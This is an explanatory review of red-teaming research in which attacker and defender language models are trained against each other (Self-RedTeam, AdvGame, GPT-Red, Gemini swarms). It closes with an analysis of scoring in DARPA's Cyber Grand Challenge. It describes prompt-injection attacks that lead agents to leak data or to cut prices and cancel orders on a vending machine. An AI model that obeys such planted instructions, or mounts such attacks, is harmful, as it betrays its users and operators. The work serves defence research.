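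Wen and colleagues use a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender must give a best reply to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. A defender that refuses everything fails this requirement if a helpful answer to a harmless question earns more than a refusal.

The stricter definition also gives a stronger safety guarantee. If a defender varies its replies to the same prompt, Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that they are safe on average. But a defender that always makes a best reply never gives one that scores below the best available. Refusing always scores at least 0, so every reply it might give is safe. Training only approximates this equilibrium, though, and the defender gets no direct practice on prompts that never come up.

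### When both roles share weights

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that a shared model makes a poor attacker, because the updates for its two roles collide. Let $x$ be the attacker's prompt, $y$ the defender's reply and $r$ the defender's reward, so that the attacker's reward is $-r$. The model has one set of weights, $w$. It writes the prompt with probability $\pi_w(x)$ and the reply with probability $\pi_w(y\mid x)$. If $J_D$ and $J_A$ are the average rewards of the defender and attacker, the combined gradient is

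$$\nabla_w J_D + \nabla_w J_A = \operatorname*{avg}_{x,\,y}\; r(x,y)\,\Big[\nabla_w \log \pi_w(y\mid x) \;-\; \nabla_w \log \pi_w(x)\Big]$$

Each gradient inside the brackets is the change to the weights that would make a piece of text more likely. If the defender resists the attack, $r$ is positive, and the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack works, $r$ is negative, and the update makes the attack more likely and the bad reply less likely.

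Each of these changes makes sense by itself, since an attacker should drop what fails and repeat what works. The problem is that both changes alter the same weights. If the defender alone takes a small step of size $\eta$, the attacker's average reward changes by about

$$\eta\;\nabla_w J_A \cdot \nabla_w J_D$$

When the attacker and defender share weights and their gradients point in opposing directions, improving the defender makes the attacker worse. La Malfa and colleagues expect the model to settle into a "stagnant middle ground" where neither role is very good. With separate weights, a defender update can still lower the attacker's success by giving it a tougher opponent, but it can't damage what the attacker has learned.

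This shows that the updates can interfere, but not how much. A large network may use partly different weights for the two roles, since each has its own instructions. The formula also leaves out Self-RedTeam's separate averages, which are meant to help one model learn both roles.

La Malfa and colleagues tested the idea by comparing ABS with Self-RedTeam on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each attack had worked:

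| Attacker | Target | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | Untrained model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Untrained model | 18% | 9% |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam's defender | 17% | 18% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS's defender | 6% | 6% |

The first two rows have the same target, so they compare the attackers directly. The ABS attackers did better by 17 and 15 points, which is unlikely to be chance even with only 100 requests. The last two rows change both the attacker and the defender, so they don't show on their own that the shared-weight defender is also "markedly more permissive", as La Malfa and colleagues conclude. At 7 billion weights, the ABS attacker's odds of success were 3.2 times Self-RedTeam's against the untrained model and 3.4 times in cross-play. The stronger attacker explains nearly all of the gap at that size, and the two defenders could be about equally good.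 At 3 billion the ratios were 2.5 and 3.2, so a better defender could explain more of the gap.

The ordinary safety tests fit this reading. ABS beat Self-RedTeam on all seven measures of how well the defender handles harmful requests at 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it won on three and tied on one, and at 14 billion it won on only two. The 14-billion-parameter ABS defender gave harmful answers to 2.2% of undisguised harmful requests, compared with 0.5% for Self-RedTeam and 1.7% for the untrained model.

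Separating the weights therefore seems to have helped the attacker at both sizes tested, but clearly helped the defender only in the smaller model. This is uncertain because the comparison also replaces full training with small adapters, which sometimes failed completely and produced only exclamation marks. ABS's attacks were also longer, averaging 251 tokens (words or parts of words) at 7 billion weights, compared with 90 for Self-RedTeam. Training a single shared adapter with the same settings would better isolate the effect of separating the weights.

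Paulus and colleagues have a more practical reason to keep the roles apart. They argue that a shared model is unsafe to release as a defender because it can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions. Training two models lets a developer release the defender and keep the attacker private.

### The dispute over zero-sum rewards

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC use rewards that are almost zero-sum, which Paulus and colleagues reject because the attacker could then win by causing gibberish.

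That objection applies to a judge like AdvGame's, which compares how well the defender answered or deflected a request, because gibberish does neither. Self-RedTeam's judge instead gives three yes-or-no labels, and would probably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. With MAGIC's reward sizes, gibberish would then earn the defender 0.5 on a harmful request and the full 1.5 on a harmless one, so the attacker would have little to gain from causing it. However, a defender could then earn the full reward by answering harmless questions with nonsense. Self-RedTeam discourages this with a penalty for drifting from the original model and with its supervised examples.

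The bonuses also mean that Self-RedTeam isn't strictly zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat them as rules of the game. If the attacker must keep harmless seeds harmless and both sides must follow the required format, the game within those rules is zero-sum and the safety theorem still applies. In practice, training can only penalise rule-breaking, not prevent it, so the theorem holds approximately if the penalties are large enough.

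There is little direct evidence about which kind of reward works better, because AdvGame changed several other things at once. The closest comparison is a version of AdvGame that keeps the separate models and new rewards, but learns from numerical scores, as Self-RedTeam does. The standard version learns from a judge that picks the better of two replies, on the grounds that language models are better at choosing than at scoring. Paulus and colleagues' attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B were as follows (DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts that people have shared online):

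| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame with choices | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

Separate models and non-zero-sum rewards together explain at most the improvement from the first row to the second. On HarmBench and DAN, most of the improvement came after the second row. MAGIC, whose rewards are almost zero-sum, cut harmful replies on WildGuardTest nearly as far as AdvGame did.

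The non-zero-sum view is a more convincing description of real attackers, since someone looking for dangerous instructions gains nothing when a chatbot refuses to help a stranger with homework. But an attacker used for training can have a different objective from a real one. Both Self-RedTeam and AdvGame reward it for provoking needless refusals, because the defender needs practice in avoiding them.

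Attackers and defenders can both become more skilled even when their rewards are zero-sum. In MAGIC, one side's reward in a round is almost exactly the other's loss, yet both sides performed better against untrained opponents after training.

### How much a learning attacker adds

All of these methods are based on the assumption that a defender learns more from an attacker that is also learning. When Liu and colleagues added supervised examples to both self-play and training against stored attacks, self-play produced a safer 14-billion-parameter defender on some tests. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play and 50.5% after training against stored attacks, but the rates on DAN were about the same (10.6% and 10.4%).

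Paulus and colleagues replaced AdvGame's learning attacker with one that learned only to follow the required format. Attack success rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak, but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench. Changing two less prominent parts of the method had a larger effect on HarmBench. Scoring replies one at a time raised attack success to 14.1%, and generating training examples from the latest weights, instead of a moving average of recent ones, raised it to 19.9%.

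In MAGIC, the learning attacker made the defender less safe on WildJailbreak but more useful. The table compares three ways of training the same Qwen2.5-7B defender:

| Training | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Suspicious-looking harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
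| Learning attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

When trained without an attacker, the defender learned to refuse any prompt that looked suspicious, even if it was harmless. Practice against rewritten prompts mostly taught it to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it learned this better when the attacker was also being trained than when the attacker was frozen. If attack success had been the only measure, co-training would have appeared to make the defender worse.

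The attacker also has to start out strong enough to expose the defender's failures. According to *Learning to Attack and Defend*, if neither side is prepared, the defender dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The defender then has few failures to learn from. Average attack success on WildJailbreak was 32.1% when the attacker started unprepared and 21.8% when it started prepared, although results varied widely across the three runs of each setting. A larger attacker also helped the defender, whose failure rate on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2% when the attacker had 14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

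AdvGRPO's attackers ended up using a narrow set of tactics, which may explain why the best defender still gave harmful replies to 24.0% of DAN prompts, down from 39.3%. When the researchers rewarded an attacker for less predictable wording, its success rate fell by about ten percentage points, and it mostly found new ways to phrase the same few tactics. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly, or training against a more varied pool of defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

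## OpenAI's GPT-Red and tests with unfamiliar attackers

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest documented example of training an attacker and defenders against each other. Wallace and colleagues trained it to find prompt injections, using roughly as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a production GPT-5 model. They then used its attacks to help train GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched in July 2026. The academic methods, by comparison, train models of a few billion weights for a few hours.

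The paper covers controlled experiments, the training of GPT-Red and the training of GPT-5.6. The controlled experiments are the most direct test of co-training because they are the only cases where it is clear that the attacker and defender kept learning from each other.

### How a round works

Each round starts with an ordinary job for an AI agent, such as researching a question on the web or fixing a program. The training system picks a defender, a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the agent leak simulated private data. The attacker can alter only a few unprotected files or one thing the agent is about to read, such as a web page or an email.

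Before submitting its attack, the attacker can try drafts on the defender. It sometimes receives a full record of the defender's response, often including the probability the defender gave each word. Wallace and colleagues found that, for an attacker that wasn't learning, refining one attack over successive queries worked much more often than making the same number of independent attempts. The system then inserts the final attack, lets the defender continue from that point, scores both sides and updates them through reinforcement learning.

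The attacker is usually rewarded for reaching its goal, while the defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and also finishing the user's task, which discourages it from refusing too often. The game is closer to zero-sum for direct prompt injections, in which a chat user tries to override the developer's instructions. In these cases, a program can often check who won, and one side's reward is often the opposite of the other's.

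Code and language-model judges reject any attack that changes something a real outsider couldn't reach, or that doesn't fit the format of the page or file it imitates. Rejected attacks earn no reward. Without these checks, the attacker could earn reward by cheating, and the defender would practise against attacks that can't happen.

### The controlled experiments

Wallace and colleagues used direct injections for the controlled experiments. The attacker started from an internal model trained only to be helpful, and the defender started from a smaller GPT-5-series model. During training, the attack success rate rose when the attacker found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to stop it.

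That curve can't show whether either side improved overall, so the researchers also ran cross-play, which tests attackers against defenders saved at different points in training. Later attackers beat nearly all the saved defenders more often than earlier attackers did. Attackers trained against a defender that wasn't learning did well mainly against that defender and were more prone to mode collapse. Wallace and colleagues mention this last comparison without publishing the data, but it fits what Liu and colleagues found with a frozen defender.

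Defenders gained from a learning attacker too. The researchers trained defenders against a frozen attacker, a frozen one that could practise on the defender, and one that was also learning. Defenders facing the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on held-out tests. However, of the six sets of direct injections used to test robustness, five came from OpenAI's own attackers, mostly trained ones, and one came from human players of a public online game. A defender that practised against a similar attacker may therefore have had an advantage on these tests.

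The cross-play results could also show which side gained more on that task, but Wallace and colleagues use them only to show that the attacker improved.

In early runs with a single defender, the researchers found that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they added more defenders, especially ones that were robust to different attacks. In one demonstration, an early attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, and the attacks it found for one did not always work on the other eight. It had learned to probe each defender for its particular weaknesses instead of relying on one attack that worked on all of them.

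### GPT-Red as an attacker

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It trained on the full range of tasks against OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. The paper describes these defenders as learning alongside GPT-Red in one place and as past models in another, so it's unclear how much they changed during the final run.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red outside its training tasks by recreating scenarios from a 2025 public prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%, according to Wallace and colleagues' post announcing the model. The paper adds that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may think of kinds of attack it would miss.

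GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, so comparing the two measures the effect of training better than comparing GPT-Red with people. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human red-teamers when it had a single attack and no practice. It did much better when it could practise on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. So some of GPT-Red's lead over people probably comes from practice during the test, and the rest from training.

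GPT-Red outperformed GPT-5.5 most clearly on difficult targets. Both attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks that were new to GPT-Red. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. GPT-Red also successfully attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

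These results show that GPT-Red's skill carries over to new tasks and targets. The same skill would make it dangerous if misused, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

### GPT-5.6 as a defender

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's adversarial training, so GPT-Red didn't learn from GPT-5.6's defences. Over several releases, though, the process looks more like slow co-training. OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.2 (according to the paper) or GPT-5.3 (according to the post), and those models then became targets for stronger attackers.

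Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 in several ways. The table converts their results to attack success rates:

| Test | Attack success against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red in the recreated competition (indirect) | Under 4% of attempts |
| Stronger attacks, new datasets and coding tasks (indirect) | From 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the competition (indirect) | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
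| One family of attacks found by an early GPT-Red (direct) | 4.1%, compared with 94.8% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's attacks on Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model (direct) | 0.05% |

The second row is the hardest test of whether GPT-5.6 learned something general. For one part, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on another defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each type of task, and all agentic coding, out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. Some of the failures may be grading errors, which the researchers say can keep any model from a perfect score. The researchers also picked many of these attacks for their strength, so the results don't show how often an ordinary attack would succeed.

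The accompanying post reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities didn't decline and that the researchers also checked for over-refusal, so the model doesn't seem to have become more robust by doing less.

The improvement didn't extend to every kind of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol resists jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injections. That may explain the difference, because a defender gets little practice against attacks its attacker hasn't learned to make.

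### Why these results don't rank the two gains

The attack success rates of 84% against GPT-5.1 and under 4% against GPT-5.6 are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of scenarios and the second is a share of attempts. The share of attempts is usually lower when the attacker gets several tries at each scenario.

The post reports that Sol failed one sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test as the company's best production model of four months earlier. Some of that gain could come from general improvements, because GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many ways besides its practice against GPT-Red. To isolate GPT-Red's contribution, OpenAI would need to compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

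The order of training also favoured the defender. GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red didn't then train on GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could still adapt within a test by trying drafts, so this was a harder test than replaying old attacks. But in the Go experiments, an attacker that had stopped winning against an improved KataGo recovered with more training. A fairer test of GPT-5.6 would train a new attacker against the finished model.

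Both roles clearly improved, but GPT-Red's published results can't show which one improved more.

### What happened to 12 other defences

Many defences that did well in their developers' tests have done badly in tests by outsiders. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other groups attacked 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attackers adapted to each defence and used far more computing power than the original tests, and they succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences.

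Three of the 12 defenses trained a model on examples of attacks. Against one of these, MetaSecAlign, a standard set of prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time, but an adaptive attacker succeeded 96% of the time. Another, Circuit Breakers, failed on every request in a jailbreak test.

Data Sentinel, which detects injected instructions, is a more worrying case for co-training. Its developers used a min-max objective to train it against a simulated worst case, so that it would withstand adaptive attackers. But a new attacker that they hadn't simulated learned to get past it, and was about as successful at making the protected model do the wrong task as it was with an unprotected model.

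The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 human attackers. On a subset of the scenarios, the humans collectively beat the defence every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A year later, GPT-Red far outperformed humans in OpenAI's test. The two tests used different targets and rules, but they suggest that trained attackers have improved quickly, and that a defence tested only against the automated attackers of 2025 could now be vulnerable.

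### When both sides double their compute

Howe and colleagues asked whether a defender can stay ahead by spending more on training. They held attack success at 2% and measured how much compute the attacker needed to reach that level as the defender trained for longer. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the results lie roughly on a straight line for each model, so

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

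where $s$ is the slope of the line. If $s = 1$, the attacker has to double its compute whenever the defender does. If $s = 0.5$, to pick a number for illustration, the attacker only has to double its compute when the defender quadruples its own. The slope was below 1 for every model they studied, which favours the attacker.

They measured this on classifiers, such as spam filters, built from language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. In each training round, they searched for 200 new attacks on the current model, added them to a pool and trained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary examples. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks.

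Defenders did worse against unfamiliar attacks. Larger models kept most of their protection when the attacker placed its text near the end of the input instead of at the very end, but no model reliably stayed protected when the text came at the start.

Larger models also took more compute to attack when the same amount of compute went into defending them, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. But size helps only in combination with adversarial training. Without it, one spam filter was easier to attack than another that was over 50 times smaller. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a reanalysis of the same data, estimates that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as the number of weights to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). At that rate, a model ten times as large would need about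 four times as much compute for defensive training and ten times as much for its original training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* makes no claim about today's leading models.

The attacker's and defender's compute aren't comparable in absolute terms, because Howe and colleagues measure the compute used to attack one input, while the defender trains once and protects every input. An attacker who needs only one success uses very little compute, but one who needs a separate attack for each of a million inputs uses a million times as much. Most of the tests also used simple classifiers and attackers that searched without learning. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports a similar pattern for small chatbots, in which making the model larger doesn't reliably help the defender, but giving the attacker more compute reliably helps the attacker.

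### A new attacker for GPT-5.6

The closest thing to the missing test of GPT-5.6 is *Climbing the Hill*, a study from two American universities. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with only 4 billion weights against Luna and Terra, the two GPT-5.6 models that are smaller and cheaper than Sol. They tested it on AgentDyn, a set of 560 prompt-injection cases in shopping, software development and daily life, but trained it only on the software cases.

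At first the models looked perfect. Two earlier methods for training attackers succeeded in none of the cases against either model, because every early attempt failed and the attackers had nothing to learn from. A different training procedure got past that obstacle, with very different results. The table compares them with the share of known attacks that each model resisted in OpenAI's own test of agents that search and use tools:

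| Model | Known attacks resisted, OpenAI's test | Cases in which at least one of ten new attacks worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94.6% | 45.0% |

The two models hold up almost equally well against the known attacks but very differently against the new attacker. Part of the gap between the two columns comes from allowing ten attempts. On a single attempt, the attacker succeeded 69.6% of the time against Luna and 18.3% against Terra, which is still much more often than the earlier tests suggested.

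Training against a particular model makes an attacker much more effective against it. The attacker trained on GPT-5.6 beat Meta's model Muse Spark 1.2 in 35.5% of cases without further training, and in 82.3% after training against it. The retrained attacker also beat the newer Muse Spark 1.3, which it had never faced, in 73.9% of cases, even though Meta had reported that the update resisted prompt injection better.

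These results also show how much the attacker improved outside its training game. Before training, the attacker, a small model, almost never succeeded against any of these targets. Yin and colleagues found that after training it could beat six models it hadn't trained against, with success rates ranging from 21.8% against Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% against a DeepSeek model. It succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna, the successor to GPT-5.6 Luna. On a different benchmark, AgentDojo, at least one of its ten attempts succeeded in 72.5% of cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and 29.9% against Terra.

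OpenAI's adversarial training may still have helped a great deal, since these models might have done much worse without it. But a low success rate for GPT-Red doesn't guarantee a low success rate for a new attacker.

### Comparing models and measuring effort

A test that uses an outside attacker can still be biased against some models. The security company Gray Swan tests agents with Shade, an attacker it trained. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes one of these tests, warns against comparing models by their scores because Shade trained against Anthropic's Claude models. A Claude model could look weaker than its rivals because Shade's training made it better at attacking Claude models.

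Newer models aren't always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, attacks compromised the agent in 19.6% of runs on average across models, as judged by a language model. GPT-5.4 was compromised less often (12.6%) than the older GPT-5 (26.3%), but more often than the small GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). Attacks can also do damage without reaching their goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of tasks it completed usefully dropped from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

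Some testers measure how long a jailbreak takes to develop, which can show a defender's progress even when the attacker always succeeds eventually. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports breaking every system tested, but the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, a 42-fold increase. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version.

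### Gemini against Gemini

Google DeepMind has published a table that does allow a ranking, though of successive models and not of two sides trained together. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had four Gemini models attack one another in 100 scenarios. Each attacker ran as a team of 16 agents that shared notes, and the table shows how often it succeeded within 150 queries to the defender:

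| Defender | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | Attacker: 3.7 Flash | Attacker: 3.8 Flash | Attacker: 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3.6 Flash** | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| **3.7 Flash** | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| **3.8 Flash** | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| **4 Argon** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

The defender gained more than the attacker, whichever opponent stays fixed. Replacing the oldest attacker with the newest raises attack success by 13 to 48 percentage points, depending on the defender. Replacing the oldest defender with the newest lowers attack success by 83 to 89 points, depending on the attacker. The defender's gain is also larger in log-odds, at 5.4 to 7.4 compared with 1.8 to 3.4 for the attacker. The log-odds calculation counts zero successes as half a success.

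The comparison favours the defender because the attackers weren't trained specifically to attack. They were general-purpose models with a search program and a store of strategies that had worked before. A trained attacker like GPT-Red might have gained much more. Raising the limit from 150 queries to 320 also increased Argon's success rate against itself from 13% to 34%. On the other hand, Kurakin and colleagues switched off the extra safeguards that Google puts around its models, so attacks on the finished products would probably succeed less often.

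The test also avoids a weakness of older benchmarks. Under 1% of the attacks that people wrote for a public competition succeed against recent Gemini models, but this may not mean that Google has nearly solved the problem, because a model may resist those attacks only by detecting that the requested action is harmful. Kurakin and colleagues instead asked the attacker to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so the defender had to detect that the instruction came from the wrong source.

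The newer Gemini models' resistance probably comes from training aimed at prompt injection rather than from general capability. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are open-weight models that score well on standard capability tests, but Argon successfully attacked them in 95 to 99% of scenarios within 150 queries.

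## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

On 4 August 2016, seven cyber reasoning systems competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in Las Vegas. Each system had to find flaws in programs it had never seen, repair its own copies and attack its six rivals' copies, without human help. The systems therefore attacked and defended at the same time, whereas each Gemini model in Google DeepMind's tests attacked in some runs and defended in others. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won $2 million; Xandra, from a team called TECHx, won $1 million; and Mechanical Phish, from Shellphish, a hacking team based at the University of California, Santa Barbara, won $750,000 (DARPA, 2016).

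The systems competed but did not train against each other. Their developers wrote the methods in advance, and Brumley (2018), who led the Mayhem team, notes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that such a machine looks only for the kinds of flaw its programmers specified. The contest can therefore show how a set of rules rewards attack and defence, but not how co-training changes either.

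Brumley also writes that the contest let attackers and defenders "learn from each other". He is referring to a rule that the organisers gave every team's repaired programs to its rivals, who could then look for remaining flaws. The systems seem to have learned little this way. Some teams added code to their repairs that crashed or slowed analysis tools, and Team Shellphish (2017) say in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that they didn't dare run their heavier analysis on rivals' repairs and knew of no team that did.

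### The score for one program

The contest ran for 96 rounds over about nine hours, according to the official data archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Systems usually had 15 programs to look after in a round, and 82 appeared in all. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe how they and the other organisers scored each program in each round:

$$\text{points} = 100 \times A \times S \times E$$

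$A$ is availability, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls if a repair breaks some of the program's functions or makes the program slower or larger. $S$ is security, which is 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 if any did. $E$ is evaluation, the organisers' name for the attack score. It starts at 1 and rises by one sixth for each rival whose copy the system exploits, up to 2.

| Situation | $A$ | $S$ | $E$ | Points |
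|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle system, no working exploit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| Idle system, a rival's exploit works | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Perfect system that exploits all six rivals | 1 | 2 | 2 | 400 |
| Patch that stops every attack but halves availability | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 100 |

A patch that halved a program's availability earned as many points as leaving the program alone and letting rivals exploit it. Every patch also took the program offline for a round, during which it earned nothing. The organisers added this penalty because real companies rarely tolerate downtime.

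Failed attacks, by contrast, carried no penalty, and a system could try up to ten times per round against each program a rival was running. One team's system sent random guesses when it had no working exploit, and one of them succeeded. A successful attack on one rival earned the attacker up to 33 points. If nobody else had exploited the victim's copy of the program in that round, the victim lost up to 100 points, or up to 200 if it was exploiting all six of its own rivals' copies.

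Whether a patch was worth its downtime depended on how often rivals would attack. Suppose a program will be in play for $n$ more rounds, and rivals would exploit an unpatched copy in a share $q$ of them. Without attacks of its own, a system that leaves the program alone earns $n(200 - 100q)$ points. One that installs a patch with availability $A$ earns $200A(n-1)$, assuming the patch stops every attack. Patching is better when

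$$q > 2 - 2A\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The average program was in play for about 17 rounds. Over that many rounds, a patch with no effect on availability is worthwhile if rivals would otherwise exploit the program in more than 12% of them. The threshold rises to 21% if the patch lowers availability by 5%, and to 31% if it lowers availability by 10%. A patch that halves availability is never worthwhile, because rivals can't exploit a program in more than 100% of rounds. Mayhem evaluated patches in a similar way. According to Brumley, if a patch added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem might do better to run the original, flawed program unless someone appeared to be attacking.

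### How the final changed the incentives

The rules had been much more favourable to defenders in the qualifying round, in which systems had 24 hours to analyse 131 programs. The organisers tested each repaired program against their own exploits. A system that stopped none of these exploits scored zero for that program, however good its attack was.

In the final, the organisers expected systems to keep replacing their programs, which would probably have made the prepared exploits useless after the first round. So they counted only attacks by rivals. Price and colleagues compare the two sets of rules using simple strategies, which in the final face a single opponent that does nothing:

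| Strategy | Qualifying round | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and repair perfectly | 4 | 4 |
| Repair only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

These scores leave out the factor of 100 and the downtime for patching. Under the final's rules, a system that only attacked could do as well as one that also repaired its programs, and repairing a flaw that nobody exploited earned nothing extra. (DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge had no attacks between teams and scored systems on finding and repairing flaws.)

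### An idle system would have come third

Based on the published data, a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points. In each of the 1,422 program-rounds (one program in one round), it would have received 100 points if any team's exploit for that program worked on anyone, and 200 points otherwise. The table compares this total with the official scores and with Team Shellphish's counts of successful attacks.

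| System | Score | Successful attacks on rivals | Program-rounds in which rivals exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 187 | 160 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 214 | 61 |
| Idle system (estimate) | 258,500 | 0 | 259 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 402 | 68 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 265 | 87 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 392 | 104 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 22 | 189 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 210 | 127 |

The estimate has two main weaknesses. It relies on the organisers' scores for each round, not all of which were checked against the formula. It also misses any exploit that a team launched only after all its rivals had patched the flaw, because such an exploit would have failed against every rival even though it would have worked on an idle system.

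Team Shellphish made a harsher assumption, that once anyone had exploited a program, the idle system would lose security points on it in every later round. This gave the idle system an estimated 255,678 points, still more than Mechanical Phish's actual score. They acknowledge that rivals might have held back exploits that no longer worked on anyone, but think this was rare because Mayhem had patched only ten programs, so most flaws could still be exploited on at least one system. Neither estimate counts the extra points that rivals would have earned by attacking an idle system. At up to 33 points each, about 37 successful attacks on it would have put Mechanical Phish back ahead on the harsher estimate.

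Mayhem's breakdown during the contest provides a partial check. It captured its last flag, the organisers' proof of a successful attack, in round 49 and was offline for most of the second half. From round 50 onwards it earned 125,028 points, almost the same as the 125,300 estimated for an idle system. Xandra, which worked throughout, earned 126,566 in the same rounds, only 1% more. Mayhem gained its whole lead over an idle system in the first half, and its rivals could hardly reduce that lead once Mayhem went offline.

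### Why good attackers and defenders scored badly

Xandra's results show that a strong defender could do well without being among the best attackers. *Xandra* (Nguyen-Tuong, Davidson and Hiser, 2018) reports that the system came first in security and second in availability, but only fourth in proving flaws. Mechanical Phish made the most successful attacks and was nearly as hard to exploit, yet it finished 7,584 points behind Xandra.

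Availability accounts for most of the difference. If Mechanical Phish had kept every program fully available, its attacks and defence would have earned between 284,000 and 291,000 points. This is a range because an attack earns half as much if a rival has exploited the attacker's own copy of that program in the same round. Mechanical Phish therefore lost at least 30,000 points through downtime and faulty or slow patches. By the same calculation, Xandra lost 20,000 to 23,000 and Mayhem less than 5,000. Mayhem won even though rivals exploited it in more than twice as many program-rounds as either of the other two.

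Mechanical Phish lost so much because it patched nearly everything. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) say in *Mechanical Phish* that Team Shellphish chose this strategy a few hours before the contest, encouraged by how well its patches had done in testing. The team had also expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs. At that rate, patching everything would have been sensible, as the thresholds above show. But Price and colleagues report that the competitors proved only 20 of the 82 programs vulnerable, and that an idle system would have been open to a working exploit in 18% of program-rounds.

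The patches were also worse than expected. In tests on older programs, fewer than 2% of the patches had broken the program or slowed it too much. In the final, Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 programs and had to withdraw 17, ten because they broke the program and seven because they hurt performance. A timing bug also led it to submit different patches for the same program in successive rounds, and each one caused more downtime. It lost about 17,000 points from downtime alone.

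Team Shellphish recalculated Mechanical Phish's score under other strategies, keeping its rivals' actions the same:

| Mechanical Phish's strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, and patch everything (what it did) | 254,452 | Third |
| Do nothing | 255,678 | Third |
| Attack, and never patch | 267,065 | Second |
| Attack, and patch a program only after attacking it | 271,506 | First |

Starting from an idle system's score, the contest's best attacker gained 11,387 points by attacking, then lost 12,613 by patching everything. Patching only after an attack would instead have added another 4,441 points. A working exploit meant that rivals might soon have one too, so this strategy would have limited patching downtime to the programs most likely to need patches. Price and colleagues similarly conclude that patching only after a successful attack would have raised scores.

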